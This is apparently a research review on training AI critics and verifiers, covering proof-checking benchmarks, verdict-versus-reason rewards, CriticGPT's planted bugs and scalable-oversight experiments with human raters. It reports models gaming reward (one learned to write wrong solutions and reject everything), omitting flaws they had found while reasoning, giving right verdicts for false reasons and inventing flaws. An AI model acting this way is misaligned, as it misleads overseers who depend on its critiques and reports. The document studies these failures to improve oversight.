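| Model | Undergraduate proofs written correctly | Doctoral proofs written correctly | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
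|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Across all 11 models, requiring the right reasons for rejecting a proof cut the score on invalid proofs by 12.3 points on average. GPT-5.5 lost 18 points, about a quarter of its original score. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 3 because it had accepted most of the invalid proofs, so a small gap between verdict and critique can mean that both are poor.

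The proofs were harder to judge than a typical batch because the researchers kept only those on which one model's repeated verdicts disagreed. The results therefore don't show how often these models would miss an error in an ordinary proof.

Subtracting the writing scores from the checking scores would also be misleading, because accepting or rejecting at random gets half of the proofs right, while writing at random gets none. A better comparison is whether the models that write good proofs also check well. On the 31 doctoral problems that appeared in both tests, better writers rejected more invalid proofs for the right reasons (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings). But they tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), so writing ability was only weakly correlated with overall checking ability (0.21). GPT-5.5 wrote correct proofs for 62% of these problems, the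 most of any model, but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it checked. GLM-5.2 wrote correct proofs for 36% and had the best overall checking score. With so few problems, the exact ranking is uncertain.

In the full checking test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. These mistakes resemble invented flaws. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, 25 of which were incomplete or had a similar structural fault, although such faults accounted for only 2 of the 94 failures when it wrote proofs itself. Kong and colleagues infer that being able to avoid an error does not make a model able to detect it. That may be right, but GPT-5.5 was checking proofs from various models, and weaker models make more errors of this kind, so there were more for it to miss.

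Training reduced at least part of the problem. Kong and colleagues started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a fairly small open model that rejected 51.6% of the invalid proofs in a held-out set of 94. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts raised this to 67.3%, and rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 72.1%. They then added more expert-marked proofs and repaired versions of faulty ones, and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. The finished system rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones, compared with 80.0% and 63.2% for GPT-5.5. This comparison scored only verdicts, so the system's critiques may have improved by more or less than its verdicts did.

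### Flaws that a model finds and leaves out

Verdicts and critiques can also differ simply because the model finds a flaw and does not mention it. Many current models write out their reasoning before the final response, so researchers can compare the two. *RPCBench* (2026) did this with requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. Across seven models, the final answer did not mention the faulty premise in 27% of the responses whose reasoning had identified it.

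*MMPCBench* (2026) found the same effect in five models that handle images as well as text. On average, the models left 46% of the flaws they found while reasoning out of their responses. They were about equally good at finding flaws but differed much more in how many they reported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28%, and GLM-4.6V 63%.

Both benchmarks test whether a model raises a problem without being asked, so a critic told to list flaws would probably omit fewer. In these omissions, the model has already put the flaw into words, and training only has to get those words into the answer. That remedy might not work for every missing critique, because when a discriminator reacts to a contractor's writing style, there may be no flaw to describe.

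## Is critique harder to train than generation, and why?

A developer can train a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding answers that match an answer key, and each entry in the key can be used to mark any number of attempts. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 16,000 problems, with five attempts at each problem in each of ten passes. That made roughly 800,000 attempts, which could all be marked using the key without anyone reading them.

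To train a critic, the developer needs examples of flawed work, each labeled with where the flaw is and what it is. They also need some assurance that the labels don't miss any flaws. Otherwise a critic loses reward for reporting a real flaw that isn't labeled, and loses nothing for missing it. These labels are also harder to reuse than an answer key, because another wrong solution to the same problem may go wrong in a different place, and someone has to look for the flaw again.

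The number of examples may not be the main obstacle. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves a bound for a developer who has to pick a good verifier from a finite set H that contains a perfect one. To be sure, with probability 1 − δ, that the chosen verifier fails on at most a share ε of problems, the developer needs about this many training problems:

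(1/ε) × (log |H| + log(1/δ))

With a million candidate verifiers and both ε and δ at 1%, this comes to only about 1,840 problems. But the result assumes that the developer can list every acceptable proof of each training problem, so that the first step that departs from all of them can be labeled an error. Nobody could write such a list for most real work, so the hard part is getting the labels.

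### Critiques are hard to rate

Developers can instead ask people to rate critiques, much as raters compare answers in RLHF. McAleese and colleagues did this for CriticGPT and report, among other problems, that raters can't always tell whether an obscure claim is true. In one of their examples, CriticGPT reviews a short encryption function. It complains that the code imports its library under a name that could clash with an outdated, insecure library, and that the code ignores the tag that would reveal whether somebody had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this function describes a bug that does not exist, but they don't say which. A programmer who has never used the library would have to read its documentation to find out. Even their contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, sometimes lacked the knowledge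 of a particular library that a task required.

Omissions are even harder for raters to catch, because a critique that makes two true but minor points looks complete to a rater who has not found the serious bug. Raters also respond to style, so training on their preferences can produce critiques that are better written without being more accurate.

As a result, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code was better. They agreed more when the code contained a planted error with a written description, because they could check whether each critique mentioned the error. Critics trained only on unmodified code were much worse at catching bugs, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the low agreement led to a worse reward model.

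### A right verdict does not need a right reason

When the correct answers are known, a developer can train a critic without raters by rewarding correct verdicts. The critic reads a solution, writes a critique and ends with "right" or "wrong", and a program checks this verdict against the answer key. This is inexpensive, but the reward doesn't depend on the content of the critique.

Suppose a solution has ten steps and only step 7 is wrong. Two critics reject it. One blames step 7, and the other blames a step at random, so it picks the right step one time in ten. Both critics earn the same reward because both verdicts are correct, and this stays true however many such solutions they review.

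The effect on training is easy to calculate. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several critiques of the same solution, and each critique's reward counts only in comparison with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are five critiques of the ten-step solution, first with one point for the right verdict, then with a second point for blaming the right step:

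| Critique | Reward, verdict only | Advantage | Reward, verdict and step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects, blames step 7 | 1 | +0.5 | 2 | +1.6 |
| Rejects, blames step 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects, blames step 4 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects, blames step 9 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | −1.6 |

With the verdict reward, training strengthens the three false critiques as much as the true one. If all five critiques had rejected the solution, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the group, even if four of the five blamed the wrong step.

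A critic can often reach the right verdict on a flawed solution without finding the flaw. It can solve the problem itself and compare results, as many of Zhou and colleagues' verifiers did, or it can guess. A guess between two verdicts is right half the time, while a guessed answer is right one time in a thousand in a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A right answer is therefore much better evidence of sound reasoning than a right verdict is of a sound critique.

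Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models give the right verdict for a bad reason. The models compared pairs of responses, and the team checked each critique against one that a person had written for the same pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and RM-R1, a much smaller model trained as a judge, for 44%. In one example, a model correctly prefers the better of two explanations of the French Revolution but describes both as factually correct, overlooking the historical errors in the worse one. On mathematics problems, by contrast, models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. This difference is large even allowing for the strict test of critiques, in which a critic could lose credit for a real flaw that the person had not mentioned,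 and true but trivial complaints counted as flawed.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in training a verifier for proofs. Mathematicians gave each proof a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned 1 − |s′ − s| for its own score s′. A verifier that correctly scored a proof 0.5 received the full reward even if the error it described did not exist. When the team added meta-verification to the reward, the critiques improved while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so the original reward had left the critiques worse than they could have been. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) presents cases in which a reward model's explanations got worse when only its verdicts were rewarded, and in which rewarding both prevented this.

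Generators have a version of this problem too. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding final answers can improve accuracy without ensuring that the model uses its written reasoning, or that the reasoning is enough to reach the answer. Someone who only needs the answer can ignore the reasoning, but a critique consists of reasons, so if they are wrong, the reader has only a verdict.

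### The model's own errors

The problem is worse when the critic is a copy of the generator. A model often corrects the errors it recognises while writing a solution, so the errors that remain tend to be ones it doesn't recognise. Shao and colleagues saw this when they asked their generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The generator tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. If a developer trains a model on work the model itself has approved, these errors go into the training data as examples of good work.

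In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) write that the ability to catch such errors "lacks training signal". An answer key shows that a solution is wrong, but not whether the model missed a boundary case or used a lemma where it doesn't apply. They tested repeated critique and revision with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems it solved less than 20% of the time. Training the verifier on verdicts alone improved the results only marginally.

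They also measured how much the reasons help when the verdict is always right. The generator received the ground-truth verdict on each solution, and only the comments on wrong solutions varied. On the easier half of these problems, comments from the untrained model raised the final success rate by 5.2 percentage points over a stock message that the solution appeared to be incorrect. Comments from a verifier trained with the help of reference solutions added another 3.2 points. A perfect discriminator alone would therefore have missed some of the possible improvement.

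Letting a model produce its own training material can also backfire. Yang and colleagues had a model write solutions and then judge them, rewarding only correct verdicts. The model appeared to learn to write wrong solutions, which is easy, and then reject everything. Using fixed solutions written before training avoided this. When the model was also rewarded for correct solutions, the shortcut no longer worked, and solutions written during training gave better results than fixed ones.

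### Too few serious flaws, or too many

Many answers from a good generator contain no serious flaw, and a critic learns little about finding serious bugs when raters compare critiques of those answers. McAleese and colleagues give this as one reason for deliberately inserting errors into answers. A critic that has to comment on a flawless answer anyway will produce nitpicks, and raters will spend their time deciding which nitpick is better.

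On hard problems, the imbalance is reversed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, wrong solutions far outnumbered right ones, so a critic could earn most of the reward by rejecting everything. The team therefore kept one right and one wrong solution to each question and discarded questions on which all the attempts were right or all were wrong. This gave their 7-billion-parameter model a verdict accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 74.9% when they sampled solutions at random. Giving a larger reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of solution raised accuracy less, to 77.4%. However, the filter removes every question that the model always gets wrong, where a good critic would be especially useful.

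### Critics go out of date

A critic's training data goes out of date faster than an answer key, because a better generator makes different mistakes. An answer key stays correct however good the generator becomes, although the problems may become too easy to teach it anything. Shao and colleagues found that as their generator improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single attempt. Those proofs were the most useful new training data, but also the slowest for people to label, because the errors were subtler.

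*Verify to Amplify* (2026) supports this with a proof. When generators adapt to a verifier's earlier responses, a verifier trained only on fixed transcripts can need significantly more examples than one that learns by interacting with the generators.

In practice, an out-of-date critic may be only slightly worse than an updated one, at least over a short period. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained critics for creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. A critic trained once raised the generator's score on a writing benchmark from 72.3 to 76.0. Splitting the same amount of data into three rounds, and updating the critic in each round as the generator changed, raised the score to 76.7, so the fixed critic achieved most of the improvement. Human judges, however, preferred the result of the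 three-round training on 36 of 49 prompts and the other on 5.

### True critiques that do not help

Instead of rating critiques directly, a developer could also measure whether the work improves after revision. But the result then depends on the reviser as well as the critic. A strong reviser may improve the text without following the critique, and even a correct critique may not help if the reviser is too weak to act on it.

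Kim and colleagues separated these effects by changing one model at a time. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, another model rated the critiques as better, but on average the revised texts improved little more than before. When they kept the critique the same and used a larger model to revise, the texts improved much more. They also tested how much of the improvement depended on the critique's content. Rewriting raised the score by 0.97 points with no critique, 0.55 with a critique written for a different text, and 2.78 with the right critique. A developer who rewarded the critic for the full 2.78 points would therefore credit it with about a point that the generator could have gained alone.

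Their solution is to reward a critique only if it names a real weakness, the generator acts on it, and that aspect of the text improves. This suits a critic meant to guide one particular generator. It is less suitable for a critic that helps people decide whether to trust a piece of work, because a true critique is useful to them even if the generator can't fix the problem.

### What happens when researchers train both

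All these causes make it plausible that critique is harder to train than generation, but they don't prove it. Yang and colleagues provide one of the more direct comparisons. They trained models with reinforcement learning on answers alone, on critiques alone, and on both, using the same set of problems. All the models had first studied 1,339 example critiques written by GPT-5. These are the average scores, in per cent, on five sets of mathematics problems:

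| Model | Correct answers before RL | After RL on critiques | After RL on answers | After RL on both | Correct verdicts after RL on critiques | Correct verdicts after RL on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

The smallest model's results seem to support the claim, but they do not include the accuracy of its verdicts before training. Training on answers more than quadrupled its share of correct answers, while training on critiques left its verdicts only seven percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. Without the earlier accuracy, we cannot compare the two improvements. The "critique" scores also measure only verdicts, so they do not show whether the models learned to name real flaws.

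The experiment does show that the two abilities help each other. Critique training alone improved answers, though much less than answer training did, and training on both gave the best answers and the best verdicts at every size. Training on both took more computation because it converged more slowly than ordinary training on answers.

Other researchers have found larger benefits for generation from training on critiques. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on answers with the same training on critiques. It used 50,000 questions paired with answers, many of which were wrong, and had GPT-4o critique each answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 57.1% of problems across six mathematics benchmarks when trained to reproduce these critiques, and 50.4% when trained on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. For two other models, training on critiques beat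 the best version trained on answers by 3.5 and 10.4 points. The critiques were longer than the answers, which might have explained the difference, but training on shorter critiques still gave 55.2%.

A model can evidently learn a good deal of mathematics from critiques without becoming a dependable critic. The benchmarks measured answers rather than critiques, so they don't show that critique is the easier skill to train. When the team had a model critique and revise its own work, it did worse than when it answered directly, because it overlooked real errors and objected to correct solutions. The training data also had errors, with inaccuracies in about a fifth of the 50 GPT-4o critiques the team inspected.

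Training improves verdicts more directly. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images, on about 40,000 pairs of responses. Most of its reward came from matching a person's or a GPT model's verdict on which response was better. Its average score on two tests of such judgements rose from 61.3 to 68.1. Its average on nine image-reasoning tests rose from 42.1 to 45.8, close to the 46.9 of a version trained on answers. Rewarding the model only for reasoning in a set format before it answered raised the image-reasoning score to 43.9, so about half of that gain had little to do with judging.

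Training on answers, however, lowered the judging score from 61.3 to 57.2. Further training on verdicts raised it to 64.9 and slightly improved the answers. By contrast, a model trained on verdicts first lost about five points of judging ability when it was then trained on answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Training a model to answer did not make it better at verifying its own answers, but training it to verify improved its answers, on several benchmarks by about as much as ordinary training did. Wu and Raghunathan did see answer training improve self-verification slightly, but a developer can't expect to get a good discriminator just by training a good generator.

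### What a fair comparison would hold equal

"Harder to train" could mean needing more computation, data or human labour, and the answer depends on which of these a comparison holds equal.

Critique fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 50.2% on five benchmarks in 8 GPU-hours, while a reinforcement-learning method reached 50.9% in 1,152 GPU-hours. The 8 hours don't include the computation used to train GPT-4o or to have it write the 50,000 critiques. Both methods train a generator, so the comparison doesn't show how much computation it takes to train a reliable critic.

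Yang and colleagues used the same problems for generation and critique, but the answer key contains everything needed to mark an answer and only part of what is needed to mark a critique. Holding human labour equal instead would probably make this difference in information larger. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique of one piece of code, so a thousand critiques would take over 800 hours at that rate. An answer key also takes work to write, but it can be used to mark any number of new attempts.

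A fair comparison should also use tasks where the generator and the critic both produce written reasoning. Comparing a numerical answer with a written critique favours the generator, because a program can mark the number. Proofs remove this advantage, since there is no short answer to check and the generator also has to get every step right. To train a proof generator, Shao and colleagues first had to train a verifier, using proofs scored by mathematicians. The verifier then supplied the generator's reward, so the difficulty of training a critic also made the generator harder to train.

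The claim that critique is harder to train than generation is therefore too strong. Where ground truth exists, models can be trained fairly easily to judge whether work is correct, even if they start at chance and need balanced examples. Training them to give faithful reasons is harder because the easily obtained label, whether the work is right or wrong, does not show which reason is true. Kong and colleagues did improve their proof checker by rewarding its reasons as well as its verdicts, but they needed experts to mark where each proof failed.

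## Can critics be trained from human judgements, and do they help people find flaws?

The most direct way to train a critic is to have people write critiques and train a model to imitate them. Saunders and colleagues trained a model this way to critique summaries, then tested whether it helped people find flaws. Contractors received a text of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about it and a summary that answered the question. They had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with a click.

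With this help, people found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too. When judging summaries written by the model itself, people working alone found flaws in 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. People with help found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

These figures could simply mean that people accepted whatever the model suggested, since they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had contractors write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. The author of each summary then judged what the other contractors had found:

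| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

With help, people found the intended flaw far more often, and their precision hardly changed. But because they wrote more critiques overall, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

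The task was easy for people, who needed at most about ten minutes and could have read the whole text. The experiment shows that a critic helps people who would otherwise skim. It is much weaker evidence that a critic helps people who can't judge the work even after reading it closely, the people scalable oversight is meant to help. Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not carry over to harder tasks.

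### Planting bugs

McAleese and colleagues moved to a harder task, reviewing Python code written by ChatGPT. They trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques instead of having it imitate critiques. Because raters struggle to compare critiques of ordinary code, the team first had contractors put bugs into the code.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that makes a list of n empty lists, using the line `return [[] for _ in range(n)]`. A contractor changed this to `return [[]] * n`. Both versions print the same result at first, but the second makes n references to a single list, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them.

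The contractor then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review, and ran an existing critic on the altered code three times. If the critic caught the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to plant a trickier one. The team didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. The team also replaced the contractors' critic with a newer one twice during the project, so that the bugs would stay hard to find as critics improved.

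Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code: three written by models, and the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug and how good it was overall. The overall ratings were then used to train a reward model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

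A planted bug gives the rater something definite to look for. It also leaves the rest of the code typical of ChatGPT, unlike the code in an existing collection of human programmers' bugs. Critics trained only on unmodified code did so badly in automated tests, even on naturally occurring bugs, that the team did not have people evaluate them.

### Trading recall against invented flaws

After training, the team added a search that lets the user choose how thorough CriticGPT should be. Each of its comments begins by quoting a passage of the code. The search forces the critic to start a quotation, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and then forces another quotation from each. Four rounds of this produce 28 critiques of different lengths. The search picks the one with the highest total:

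total = reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages

The number m sets how much a longer critique is worth. Suppose the search has found three critiques (these scores are made up):

| Critique | Reward-model score | Quoted passages | Total if m = 0.1 | Total if m = 0.2 | Total if m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 2 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 4 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
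| Long | 0.0 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | **2.4** |

Raising m selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. A developer can change m without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value would be best for training ChatGPT, because comparing values would have meant collecting and training on a separate set of human ratings for each one. In most of their experiments, CriticGPT quoted about four passages per critique.

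### What CriticGPT achieved

Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. On code with planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's code, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The human reviewers came from the pool of experienced contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and better reviewers certainly exist. McAleese and colleagues think these reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard.

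Larger models miss fewer planted bugs even without training as critics. From this trend, the team estimated that a model would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT through prompting alone. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it extends the trend well beyond the largest model they had. The estimate also applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on.

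CriticGPT was useful outside programming too. The team ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers again without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

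The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it does not mean that the critic made people four times as good at finding flaws. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of all the answers, for instance, the problems it found would amount to 6% of the total, the same share as the second look found. About three-quarters of its reports did not reveal a serious problem. But the result does show that a critic can direct people's limited time to the answers most likely to need it.

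When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented flaws. People working alone invented the fewest flaws but missed many more real ones. Contractors who had CriticGPT's comments mostly filtered them and seldom added their own. On natural bugs, raters preferred these joint reviews to those of unaided people 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

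### Natural bugs and harder problems

The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe than the natural ones, partly because the team chose natural bugs that a person had already caught. Neither set contains the natural bugs that everybody misses, which matter most for oversight.

As a side effect of training on planted bugs, CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. Without the search, it could be less thorough on natural bugs than ChatGPT with a suitable prompt, although it also made fewer false claims. The search made up for the lack of thoroughness by producing longer critiques.

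The code was mostly short and included no multi-file projects, whereas later AI code reviewers read whole projects. McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether critiques lead to a better generator. They assumed that if raters catch more bugs, a model trained on their ratings will write better code, but they note that this could fail if the critic biases all the raters in the same way.

The team also tested directly whether critiques help people reach the right judgement. They sampled ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-contest problems until they had one that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running the code, and seeing a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The team suspects that the comparison was uneven, because finding a solution that passed took a great many attempts, while the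 critic had one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search. Even so, this was the only one of their experiments in which people found the judgement hard and an independent test could show whether they were right.

### Learning from critiques that people write

A critic can learn why work is flawed from critiques written by people, but not from ratings that only rank one critique above another. Later projects have returned to human-written critiques, using them to score a model's critiques in reinforcement learning.

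Wang and colleagues had found that models often give bad reasons for correct verdicts, so they first looked for an easy way to recognise those bad reasons. They labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and had other models judge them. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of the critiques correctly when it assessed them directly, and 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique of the same work. GPT-5-mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but the improvement is large and makes sense, because comparing two critiques is easier than checking from scratch whether a criticism is true.

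They then trained a critic that compares two responses. It earned one point for choosing the better response and a bonus if its main points matched the human critique. Most of their data had no human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the critic changed. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed turned out worse than rewarding verdicts alone. With predicted bonuses, the average verdict accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter critic on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second figure, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

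The critiques changed more than the verdicts. The new critic used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while one trained only on verdicts favoured general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised a small model's programs guided only by the critiques, 87% were correct with the new critic and 82% with the verdict-trained one.

The improvement in verdicts may not be dependable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on two other models in *EnGRICH*, using 60,000 pairs of responses, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The method raised average accuracy by 0.3 points on one model and lowered it by 0.2 on the other, compared with rewarding verdicts alone. They argue that reducing a critique to one number wastes most of the information in it.

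Their alternative is to turn human critiques into checklists. One model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make, and another checks whether the critic makes each point correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If the checklist has four points and a critique makes two correctly, omits one and misstates one, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. Omitting the misstated point instead would raise the score to 4/6, or 0.67, so a critic scores higher by leaving a point out than by getting it wrong. The score counts toward the reward only when the verdict is right. When every attempt at a pair ends in the wrong verdict, the critic is shown what one of its critiques missed or misstated and tries again, without being told which response is better.

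This raised average verdict accuracy to 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter one, both about three points higher than with verdict training. When the checklist score was removed from the larger model's reward, 26% of its correct verdicts rested on unreliable critiques, up from 17%.

Li and colleagues also used their critics to train a generator, which McAleese and colleagues had not done. Their critics replaced human raters instead of assisting them. The generator's score on an instruction-following test rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with the checklist-trained critic as judge, but fell to 83.7% with a verdict-trained one. On a test of difficult open-ended requests, its score rose from 15.2% to 21.4% with the checklist-trained critic and to 19.2% with the verdict-trained one.

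Both methods score a critique against what one person wrote, so a critic may get no credit for finding a flaw that person missed. The checklist formula also ignores anything that isn't on the list, so a critic can add an invented flaw about something else without lowering its score.

One way to get better human critiques is to check whether a model can use them to revise its work correctly. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people correct a model's descriptions of videos by writing critiques, and each critique has to lead the model to the final description. An annotator who misses an error, or doesn't explain how to fix it, can see the result in the next version. This works because the annotator can watch the video and recognise a good description, but an annotator might not recognise a good revision of a difficult proof.

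### Is it easier to criticise a critique?

If people can't judge a piece of work, perhaps they can still judge a critique of it, and if that is too hard, a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 university graduates and multiple-choice exam questions, 64 for each subject. At the first level, a person read two other people's answers, with their reasoning, and wrote a critique that ended in their own answer. At the second level, someone else read both answers and two such critiques before answering, and so on.

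Accuracy rose at each level. In mathematics, people answered 66% of questions correctly on their own, 83% after reading two answers and 91% after also reading two critiques. But the second level also involves more people per question, and pooling opinions usually helps. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes among enough first-level judgements to make the total effort similar. The second level beat these votes by between zero and four percentage points across five subjects, or at most about three questions out of 64. Most of the apparent benefit of criticising critiques came from involving more people.

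The more important test had people judge models that were better than they were at the task. The models wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques, and people gave the final answer. These are the percentages that people got right:

| Exam and model | Alone | After reading answers | After reading critiques | After reading critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
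| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

Reading the models' answers helped people a lot, and reading critiques helped further in three of the four cases. At the next level, people did slightly worse in three cases. These drops were one to three questions, too small to prove that the third level is harder, but the results give little reason to think that each level is easier than the last. At that level, people were at most four points more accurate than the models' own latest answers, and in one case slightly less accurate.

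The models gained little from criticising their own answers and critiques. When Qwen2.5-14B read two of its own answers, one right and one wrong, it settled on the right one 56% of the time. When both were wrong, it reached the right answer only 1% of the time.

Multiple-choice questions show whether a person reached the right answer, but not whether they understood what was wrong with a critique. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for measuring this, covering medicine, mathematics, science and programming, as well as a collection on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked where the reasoning in each flawed solution goes wrong or explained the error. The team then tested whether models from 2024 to mid-2025 could tell flawed solutions from sound ones and name the flaw.

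One part of the programming dataset contains arguments about whether a program is correct, which are much like critiques. The best model named the fault in 77% of the flawed arguments, but in only 40% of those that reached the right conclusion for a wrong reason. Human experts named it in 60% and 26%, although some of their apparent failures may reflect disagreement about what the main fault was. Training on verdicts alone also fails to discourage critiques that give a false reason for a correct verdict, so the critiques that most need a second critic are particularly hard for it to judge.

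The medical results raise doubts about training critics on individual experts' judgements. On solutions to difficult exam questions, a single clinician named only 34% of the flaws that the dataset's experts had identified, while the best model named 80%. A panel of clinicians would probably have done better. A clinician who misses most of the flaws can't reliably reward a critic for finding them, but might still recognise a flaw once a critic points it out.

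### When the help is wrong

A person using a critic must also recognise when it is wrong. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors working with CriticGPT left some of its invented flaws in their reviews. Later experiments with other kinds of AI assistance suggest that people often follow a model too readily.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with the model's advice on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident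 in its answers, including the wrong ones.

The way an AI presents its help also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A critique is closer to the first kind of help, since it gives the reader a conclusion. A critic might do less harm if it quoted the relevant line or source and left the verdict to the reader.

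People's agreement with a model can also make the model look better than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some after seeing a model's suggestions.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), seeing a model's suggested labels didn't make people label any faster, but it made them more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. Testing models against these assisted labels raised the models' scores, by as much as 0.56 for some labels on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic's scores could rise in the same way if developers tested it against ratings from people who had already read its critiques.

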